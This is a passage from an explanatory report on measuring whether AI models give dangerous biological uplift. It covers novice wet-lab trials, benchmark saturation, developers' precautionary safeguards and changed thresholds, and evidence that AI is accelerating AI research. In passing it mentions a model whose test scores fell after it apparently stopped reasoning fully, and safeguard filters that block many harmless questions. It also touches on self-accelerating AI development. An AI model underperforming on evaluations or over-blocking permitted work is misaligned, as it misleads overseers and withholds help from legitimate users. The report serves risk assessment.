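| **All three core tasks** | **5.2% (4 of 77)** | **6.6% (5 of 76)** |

Dividing the first group's success rate on the core tasks by the second's gives a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

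The interval is so wide because only nine people completed the core tasks, five in the internet group and four in the AI group. Two more completions in the AI group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. The AI group would have needed 13 completions to show a statistically significant benefit. The researchers had chosen the trial's size expecting far more completions, from about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group. At the internet group's actual completion rate, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

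The successes also seem to have come from a few people who were good at all the core tasks. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try to produce the virus. If success at producing the virus had been unrelated to success at assembling DNA, about two people in each group would have completed all three core tasks, but four did in one group and five in the other. The result may therefore have depended partly on which group a few able participants were randomly assigned to.

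After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It estimates that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. (The main result has the same upper limit by coincidence.) This estimate uses much more of the data, but it assumes that results on one task help predict results on the others. It also applies to a single task; for the three core tasks together, the model's estimate is 1.32 (95% range 0.69 to 2.35).

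There were other hints of a benefit. The researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them. These results overlap, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, against 63% of the internet group (P = 0.025). But the researchers tested four tasks separately, so a Bonferroni correction would require a P value below 0.0125.

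### When "no significant difference" is reassuring

In the method for clearing models described earlier, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi start by assuming that a model is dangerous, so correcting for multiple tests makes it harder to clear one. The same correction makes it harder to notice a danger in a trial like Active Site's, which starts by assuming that AI makes no difference. A small trial of this kind will also usually find no effect, whether or not the AI helps.

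Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, therefore recommend that researchers report uncorrected results alongside corrected ones, and plan studies to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. If researchers find no significant difference, they should run an equivalence test to check whether the data exclude effects outside limits chosen in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues measure effects by the uplift ratio, which is performance with AI divided by performance without it, and give a ratio of five as an example of a worrying effect.

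By that standard, the Active Site trial is fairly reassuring about mid-2025 models. Its upper limit of 2.62 is well below five, although the researchers had not chosen five as a threshold beforehand. The trial does not rule out a doubling, so it would not reassure anyone who would worry about one. At the upper limit, about 17% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks.

A ratio also omits the baseline success rate. Vaccaro and colleagues note that the ratio becomes infinite when nobody can do the task without AI, and they would treat such a result as a warning in itself. In 2024, Righetti wondered whether a 5% success rate should count as alarming. Even without AI, 6.6% of the novices in the Active Site trial's internet group succeeded at its tasks using a search engine and videos, with the laboratory and supplies provided.

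### Four times as accurate on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different result in the same month. ("In silico" means on a computer.) Novices worked on difficult biology questions and design problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Their odds of being correct were 4.16 times as high with AI as with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with AI, or roughly three and a half times as high.

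On the Virology Capabilities Test, the benchmark on which o3 had beaten most virologists, novices scored 0.051 with the internet alone and 0.277 with AI. Experts without AI scored 0.222. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The comparison favors the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The written-test scores come from only ten novices, though each answered many questions.

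The two studies used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so newer AI does not explain the gap. A more likely reason is that a novice can copy an answer from a screen. About 80% of Zhang and colleagues' participants with AI said it gave them direct answers to key questions. On many benchmarks, the models alone did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, AI alone scored 0.492 and novices using AI scored 0.253. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, AI alone and the two together, because otherwise a novice who merely passes on the model's answer looks like one who has gained a skill.

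There were exceptions in both directions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with AI scored 0.278, while the best model alone scored 0.211. On a long virology design problem, AI didn't help. Novices scored 0.534 with it and 0.582 without it. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper for that problem, which may have left the AI little to add. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result is hard to interpret.

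### Smaller trials and trials with experts

Before Active Site, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested AI assistance in a laboratory with ten employees who had never done laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of the five employees with AI completed a three-day task at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Even if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

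The pilot was more useful for showing what can go wrong. An early version let participants talk to the model and show it video, but the model's instructions often included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. A later text-based model avoided this, but its long answers slowed participants down. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which made it harder to see what the AI contributed.

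Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can finish without AI, because a trial can't show much uplift if most of the control group succeeds. But a task can also be too hard, as in Active Site's trial, where few people finished the core sequence even with AI. The Los Alamos team also suggest splitting a task into parts, so that someone who fails one part can still attempt the next. They think such trials should mainly describe where and how AI helps, since people vary too much for significance tests to be very useful. That approach suits a pilot, but a company deciding whether to release a model still needs some idea of how large the effect is.

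Most other trials have measured what people can plan on paper. Vaccaro and colleagues list several that used planning or research tasks related to biological threats. The uplift ratio was 0.94 in a RAND study of 15 teams and 1.15 in an OpenAI study of 100 people, and neither effect was statistically significant. Anthropic reported a ratio of 2.5 for Claude Opus 4. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it reported 2.1 in one trial and 1.5 in a later trial with the same kind of task, so a ratio from a single small trial is a weak basis for a threshold.

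Recent system cards, which companies publish with new models, also describe trials with experts. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview, 33 PhD-level biologists wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with the model scored 0.64 on average, about 1.7 times the 0.37 scored by those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable. In an earlier trial, experts with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those without it on a virus reconstruction exercise. Neither trial measured how much AI would help an expert do laboratory work. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting ways to study that now, because experts are harder to recruit than novices and success is harder to define in original research.

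### What the AI group got wrong

Active Site's participants did worst at tasks such as assembling DNA, where only 12 of the 77 people with AI succeeded. By the original coding, 60 of the 77 had requested materials for the task and 56 of those had requested the correct ones, so most seemed to have known what to do but lacked the manual skill to do it.

In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) explains that many of the 56 had requested several items from a list, including the correct ones. The coding gave them credit for this even if they later used the wrong ones, so the researchers looked at what each person had used in their last attempt.

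| AI group, DNA assembly task | People |
|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Coded at first as requesting the correct materials | 56 |
| Used the correct materials in the last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The success rate was therefore 41% (12 of 29) among people whose chosen approach could have worked, rather than 21% (12 of 56). The models often gave wrong advice about which materials to choose, a purely computer-based task where the researchers had expected AI to be most useful.

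Rodriguez and colleagues call 41% an upper estimate. The people who chose correctly, or who noticed that the AI was wrong, may also have been the most skilled at lab work, so the others might have failed more often even with the right materials. The recount also covers only the AI group. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but they used the looser coding. Without the same recount for the internet group, we can't tell whether the models' advice was worse than what people found for themselves.

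According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope much better with badly written questions. If all 60 people had used a workable combination and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. That would not have transformed the main result. Only 14 people in the AI group produced the virus, so at most 14 (18% of the group) could have completed all three core tasks, just above the 13 needed for a significant result. Better advice on the other tasks, or more time for them, could raise that maximum.

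The reanalysis also shows how a trial can mislead when used as a reference standard. The trial used whether people requested the correct materials as a proxy for whether they knew which materials to use, and this proxy was wrong for 23 of the 56 people. Nobody would have discovered this if Active Site had recorded only who succeeded and who failed.

### False alarm or missed effect?

The benchmarks suggested that mid-2025 models could guide people through difficult virology, but the trial found no clear benefit for novices. Either the benchmarks overstated this ability or the trial missed a real effect.

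There are good reasons to suspect a false alarm. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the details that matter. A novice may not know which details to mention, recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. Some laboratory skills are also hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group lowered its rating of how much AI had helped, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

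Hong and colleagues also found that participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. This is weaker evidence, because people who were struggling may have asked the AI more questions.

In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) found a similar gap between knowledge and judgement in much newer models. They gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to the point of a decision and asked what to do next. The best agents, running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria for a good decision. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they knew enough to choose the next one. An expert might give such a hint without thinking about it, but a novice probably couldn't. Developers have begun to build tests that look more like everyday work. OpenAI's *Measuring how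 AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks with raw experimental data, partly because images and charts chosen for scientific papers can hide the ambiguity of real results.

The trial may have missed an effect because of its low power and because of how participants used AI. They had four hours of training in general AI use before the trial, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model to spot a problem. Zhang and colleagues' novices also did worse with the models than the models could do alone. The elicitation problem therefore applies to human trials too, because the results depend on how well novices draw out the models' capabilities. Someone determined to cause harm could spend longer learning to use AI, and other developers could build tools that make it easier to use. Hong and colleagues warn against using their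 result as an estimate of the worst such models could do.

In other respects, the trial was easier than a real attempt. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and let participants do each task separately, without carrying the product of one through to the next. Participants also didn't have to hide what they were doing. Righetti says it is not yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

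Scientists also disagree about how much protection inexperience gives. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so the need for know-how gained through practice is a weak defence. The cell culture results give this some support, since more than half of the internet group succeeded at a task that supposedly depends on such know-how. But far fewer succeeded at the other two core tasks, and the reanalysis attributes only some of those failures to bad advice.

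Both explanations can be partly right, because they concern effects of different sizes. It was probably a mistake to infer from the virology scores that the 2025 models made novices five times as capable in the laboratory. Neither the scores nor the trial ruled out a smaller effect.

If people accept the trial's negative result, that the 2025 models gave novices little help, those models belong in the column for systems that lack the capability, and their high benchmark scores count as false alarms. The trial supplied no positive example to fill the empty column, so it can't be used to estimate sensitivity. Even if one appeared, a benchmark on which every leading model beats the experts would flag it along with all the others, much as the cholera definition flagged almost every patient.

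### From a harmless task to a dangerous one

A trial can check a written test against laboratory work, but the laboratory work is still a proxy for a dangerous task that nobody will test directly. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a way to measure how good a proxy it is. Experts would rate tasks on 18 features, such as complexity, the knowledge of biology required and how easily others would notice the work. A formula would turn two tasks' ratings into a similarity score. Researchers would then run uplift trials on many pairs of tasks to learn how similar two tasks must be for the uplift on one to predict the uplift on the other.

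In the paper's worked example, a harmless design task and a more worrying planning task have a similarity of 0.78, which gives an 88% chance that one is a valid proxy for the other. The ratings and the curve behind these numbers are illustrative. The example also counts a proxy as valid at a correlation of only 0.25, which would mean that uplift on the harmless task accounts for about 6% of the variation in uplift on the other. Elsewhere the paper sets the standard at 25% of the variation. Researchers can run trials only on pairs in which both tasks are safe, so they would have to assume that the relationship between similarity and validity also holds for dangerous tasks.

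For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the Active Site results before they came out. The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual results, at 30% and 40%, while the superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%.

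Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused disease outbreak, deliberate or accidental, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked about imagined repeats of the trial, forecasters gave a median of 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, and 0.3% if only 5% of participants succeeded. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory thus went with only about a doubling of the forecast risk, since much else has to happen before an outbreak. These forecasts are opinions rather than measurements, but they give an estimate of how much a trial result should matter.

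### The hierarchy of evidence and "correlates of uplift"

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks the available evidence in four tiers:

1. theoretical arguments, interviews with experts and forecasts
2. evaluations of the model on a computer
3. laboratory trials with people
4. actual incidents and near misses

SecureBio compares the second tier to test-tube studies of a new drug, which are more informative than theory and cost far less than a clinical trial. The fourth tier, an actual attack, would be the most convincing evidence, but everybody hopes it never happens. Even an attack might not settle the question, because the first people to use AI successfully would probably be nearly capable already, and investigators would have to show that they needed it.

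The ranking depends on each study being well designed. SecureBio warns that people might read a poor trial's result as "no risk" when the trial could not have detected the risk. A good benchmark may then be better evidence than a weak trial, even though benchmarks rank lower.

Estimates of what benchmarks and trials cost differ. SecureBio puts a benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and a large trial at millions. According to Righetti, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. He estimates $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test but $2.9 million for another benchmark, LAB-Bench. He also says that models overtake experts on most benchmarks within months, which shortens the benchmarks' useful life, and he thinks a shortage of skilled staff is the main obstacle to more trials. Benchmarks still have one clear advantage, which is that a company can run them on every new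 model, whereas four leading models came out while Active Site's trial was under way.

SecureBio's proposal for linking proxy tasks to real performance borrows from vaccine research. A large trial can show how well a vaccine prevents disease, but it takes a long time, so researchers look for a "correlate of protection", an easily measured blood marker, such as an antibody level, that predicts who will be protected. They can then use it to judge later vaccines more quickly. Similarly, a "correlate of uplift" would be a benchmark result that predicts how much a model helps people in the laboratory.

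To find a proxy task that predicts real performance, researchers would record where participants failed and what the AI had told them. They would then find or write benchmark tasks that cover the same mistakes, and check whether the models that gave better help in the trial also do better on those tasks. If so, a developer could run the tasks on a new model before release. The reanalysis takes a first step: it identifies particular errors the 2025 models made and reports that newer models avoid them. It does not show that avoiding those errors leads to more success in the lab.

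The vaccine comparison also shows what is missing. To find a correlate of protection, researchers need a vaccine that protects some people, so that they can compare their blood with that of people who became ill. Active Site found no clear uplift, so there is little yet for a benchmark score to correlate with. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting the uplift ratio from several benchmark scores at once:

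uplift = β₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + β₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + …

Each β is how much a higher score on that benchmark raises the predicted uplift. But each model in a trial gives only one data point, and estimating several βs requires more data points than benchmarks. The formula also assumes that uplift changes smoothly with benchmark scores. SecureBio expects that usefulness might instead jump at some level of skill, as it did when coding agents became good enough for everyday work. Nobody knows where that level is in biology.

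Trials that compare two AI models would supply data points faster. Outside biology, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This design measures the difference between models, which is what a correlate has to predict, though it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with having no AI. Righetti says that most of a laboratory trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model would be fairly easy.

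### Repeating the trial

Active Site has said it will repeat the study, and SecureBio expects the follow-ups to cover other threats and address some problems with the first design. No follow-up results appear to have been published by early December 2026. The models have changed a great deal since the first trial, so its result is a poor guide to what a novice could do now.

A repeat of the same size might be too small to show whether AI helps. If 6.6% of the internet group succeeded again, a trial would need about 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubled success rate in the AI group. After seeing the first results, forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. They had been too optimistic about AI the first time and may since have overcorrected. Easier tasks or a longer trial would produce more completions, and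 so more information, from the same number of people.

Righetti proposes large trials about twice a year, with benchmarks in between. A company would release a model based on its benchmark results, then tighten its safeguards if the next trial found more uplift than expected. He acknowledges that this works only if the company can still change course and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. It would not work for a model with published weights. He also wants companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed, because safeguards can take months to develop.

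## How developers have acted when a test could not rule danger out

A company usually has to decide whether and how to release a finished model before anyone can run a laboratory trial with it. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model with extra safeguards against a dangerous capability, without knowing whether the model had that capability. Both companies published their test results and their reasons, which show how developers choose an alarm level without a positive example to set it by.

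### Setting the alarm below the danger

Developers often begin with an easier test, one that a model should pass well before it becomes dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum describes a typical sequence in which the company first compares the new model with older ones on benchmarks, and can stop if it is clearly weaker than a model already judged safe. Otherwise, the company tests for particular skills whose absence experts think is holding attackers back. If the model has those skills, the company may simulate a large part of an attack, for example by asking novices to carry out a harmless version of it. Each stage costs more than the last. The sequence works only if every dangerous model would score high enough on the early tests to prompt the later ones. Barnett and Thiergart doubted this assumption about precursors.

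Developers can also leave a margin below the level they consider dangerous. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. The company thought that uplift of five times or more would add significant risk, and that uplift of up to 2.8 times was acceptable. For a set of long virology tasks, it treated a score below 50% as ruling the capability out and a score above 80% as evidence that the model had it. Scores in between called for more evaluation.

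Finally, a company can apply safeguards unless it has ruled the danger out. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, worked this way in 2025. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it explained that a model needed stronger protection if it had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" one. This puts the burden of proof on showing that the model is safe, as in Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's statistical test, but someone still has to decide how far below the threshold is sufficient.

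### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic tested two new models, Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.

| Test | Limits | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-planning trial (uplift) | 2.8× and 5× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
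| Long virology task 1 | 50% and 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | 50% and 80% | 63.5% | 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% (expert average) | above | above |

In the planning trial, Opus 4 gave an uplift of 2.53, which was below the 2.8 limit that Anthropic had called acceptable. The company still considered the result too close to the limit to rule the capability out. That was sensible, because each group had only eight to ten people. The group with Opus 4 scored 63% on average and the group with only the internet scored 25%, each with a stated uncertainty of 13 points. If the internet group had scored 20%, the same 63% would have given an uplift of 3.15, which is above the limit.

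The margin was also small compared with the pace of progress. Uplift had risen by 1.0 in a single release, from 1.53 for the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and was now only 0.27 below the limit.

The upper limit is harder to interpret. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that five times the internet group's 25% would be 125%, and that the card does not give the maximum score. If the maximum was 100%, no model could have reached the fivefold limit in this trial. Anthropic listed a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative but did not define the term there.

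Other evidence was also mixed. Biosecurity specialists at the consultancy Deloitte thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but both models made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Every participant in the planning trial also made critical mistakes. Anthropic said it was unsure how uplift on such a test translated into real-world uplift.

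Anthropic released Opus 4 under its stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, and Sonnet 4 under the existing ones. Sonnet 4 scored above the 50% line on both long tasks and beat the expert average on the virology questions, so neither test had ruled the capability out. Anthropic relied instead on Sonnet 4's lower uplift and on Deloitte's view that the model was about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The uplift figure came from an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the one released.

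The test results were only part of the reason Anthropic protected Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not it had established the need. The company wanted the safeguards ready early and expected to learn from running them. They included classifiers, separate AI models that block certain answers about biological weapons, and measures to prevent theft of the model's weights. Anthropic kept the option of removing the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

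### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs to complete a task. The company treated it as "High" in biology, the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledges in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

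The new model did not clearly stand out on any of the written tests. On 350 questions about faulty virology experiments, it did no better than older models, and all of them, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%. On 108 questions about mistakes in laboratory protocols, it beat the other models but scored below the 42% median of 19 PhD scientists. On questions about practical know-how, every model scored above 63%, a score higher than that of about 80% of PhD experts, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%.

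SecureBio, an outside tester, chose ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Seven outside experts who each spent three to five hours with the model thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience. They expected novices to struggle, partly because it still gave wrong details that could set even a semi-experienced person back months.

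SecureBio's testing also shows how easily a score can come out too low. Partway through, the model apparently stopped running long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. Its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's, so someone who saw only those scores might have concluded that the new model was less capable.

OpenAI based its decision on the trend. Its earlier models had already been close to the "High" level, and the company believed that several recent improvements, though each looked small, could together take a model past it. Looking at the trend can catch a gradual increase that comparing each model only with its predecessor may miss. But the system card doesn't give a score at which the accumulated improvement became too large.

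Fortune (2025) reported that the company trained the model to refuse more requests and set up systems to flag suspicious ones for expert review. OpenAI later gave GPT-5 the same precautionary classification, again without definitive evidence.

### From fixed limits to overall judgements

In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the new version puts less weight on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic also began publishing regular Risk Reports that cover all its models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company dropped its commitment to pause in some circumstances but did not weaken its existing safeguards.

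Anthropic now treats its strongest models as able to help novices with known biological weapons, so the uncertain question has become whether they could help experts create new ones. In September 2026, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not.

It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who reviews system cards in detail, quotes the main evidence from that model's card. Teams used the model on difficult design exercises, and graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what higher number would have changed it. He doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance.

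Anthropic also uses comparisons between models. In July, it reasoned that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. Such comparisons are quick, but any mistake about Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5, and Opus 5 could be much more capable in one dangerous area even if the two models have similar overall ability.

OpenAI still uses named levels, the highest of which is "Critical". On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level in hacking. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had stronger evidence by 1 September, because the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned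 them into working attacks. OpenAI confirmed the "Critical" rating. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it improved the safeguards.

### AI that automates AI research

Companies also worry that AI could speed up its own development beyond what people can manage. A test of this has to measure how fast a whole company is progressing as well as what a model can do.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report rated the risk of catastrophe from automated R&D as very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed, but mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that staff surveys about AI's usefulness are hard to calibrate, and argues that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, a possibility Anthropic's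 argument missed.

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 does measure acceleration, using two conditions summarised in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk as low that month, but with less confidence because models had saturated its best task-based tests, scoring so well that the tests could no longer distinguish between them.

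METR then examined Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

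Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in a financial filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Mowshowitz objects that the company did not count Mythos 5.2 as having met it. The comparison is approximate because METR's baseline period may not match the one in Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic's threshold of two is well inside METR's range of 1.3 to 3. Under the standard Anthropic applied to Opus 4 in 2025, such a result would not have been "sufficiently far below" the threshold, and the stronger safeguards would have applied.

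Outsiders can check little of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing.

### Changes made after results came in

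A developer that moves a threshold or rewrites a test after seeing the scores could be avoiding an unwelcome result, deliberately or not. There are also good reasons to make such changes, but readers can judge a developer's reasons only if it explains them.

| Change | Effect | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte updated the grading of Anthropic's planning trial | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift came out at 1.53; Anthropic had earlier reported 2.1 | None given with the result |
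| OpenAI removed more contaminated data from its protocol test | o3 fell from 43%, just above the median expert, to below 42% | Published |
| OpenAI replaced many of its hacking exercises | Scores fell by roughly 30–50% | Published, with older models retested |
| Anthropic re-rated the biological and chemical risk its models posed in February 2026 | From very low to low | Published |
| Anthropic rewrote its thresholds for automated AI research and new weapons | More detailed definitions | Sections in the August Risk Report |

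The grading change could have mattered most. If it accounts for the whole drop from 2.1 to 1.53, Opus 4 might have scored about 3.5 under the old grading, well above the 2.8 threshold. The company would have made the same decision, but it would have described the result as crossing the threshold rather than as a close call.

OpenAI was right to run o3 and another older model on its new hacking exercises, because the results let readers see that ChatGPT agent's lower scores came from harder exercises. CDC made a similar comparison when it counted the same SARS patients under its old and new case definitions.

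Anthropic changed its February rating because it found that its biological weapons filters had been off on the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company thought this was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but considered it more likely that other such gaps existed.

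### Should the tests be harder?

In 2024, Luca Righetti complained that dangerous capability tests could show that a model was probably safe if it failed, but not that it was dangerous if it passed, so companies responded to a pass by writing a slightly harder test. He warned that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every available test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify burdensome action. He wanted companies to agree in advance on a test so realistic that passing it would clearly justify such action, and to work backwards from there.

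By the time Anthropic tested Opus 4, its previous model had already passed the threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test, so the company declared the test saturated and relied on other evidence. Ho and Berg examined the biological tests of eight developers in June 2025 and found that models had saturated most of the public benchmarks. These benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, partly because they provided little information about hands-on skill or access to a laboratory.

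Yet Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Opus 4, because the same tests could not show that it was safe. The best defence of easy tests is that a company that waited for a model to pass a very hard one might act only once the model was already dangerous. A model's failure on the hard test would also be little reassurance. The WHO's stricter cholera definition had the same drawback.

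The 2025 decisions also show that companies will sometimes act on weak evidence. But both companies still released their models, and Righetti was more concerned about expensive measures such as pausing development. OpenAI did pause some of its work on Astra before it had firm evidence, but in that field it could soon get a direct demonstration. No one could safely run an equivalent demonstration in biology. Easy tests can therefore justify preparing safeguards or switching them on, but Righetti is probably right that much more expensive measures will need harder tests.

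It is also difficult to write harder tests fast enough to stay ahead of the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### What a false alarm costs

The opposite complaint is that precautionary safeguards get in the way of legitimate users. Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions caused Anthropic's system to switch users to a weaker model. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction at first than it ultimately wanted, and could interrupt work with no obvious connection to hacking.

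A filter would block some legitimate questions even if the model could help an attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one biology question in 100,000 comes from someone planning an attack, and that the filter wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It would block about 1,000 harmless questions for every malicious one it received. If the model can't help an attacker, blocking those 1,000 questions has no benefit.

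Safeguards can also have less obvious drawbacks. In June 2026, the first version of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 described measures, invisible to users, that made the model less effective at helping to build advanced AI models. An outside researcher testing the model's research ability might have mistaken the safeguard's effect for a lack of skill. Within days, Anthropic (2026) changed the measures to send requests for this kind of help to a different Claude model.

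Defenders of the precautionary approach reply that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not certain Opus 4 posed a severe risk, but had not ruled out that it could help a novice terrorist. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, praises OpenAI in *Risky Business* for classifying ChatGPT agent as "High" without definitive evidence. Health officials made a similar choice when they deliberately defined SARS broadly.

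Nobody has established whether the 2025 alarms were false. The Active Site trial, whose participants could use Opus 4, was too small to settle the question. Anthropic has since judged that later models are above the threshold, so starting early gave it practice with safeguards it came to consider necessary, though this does not show that Opus 4 itself needed them.

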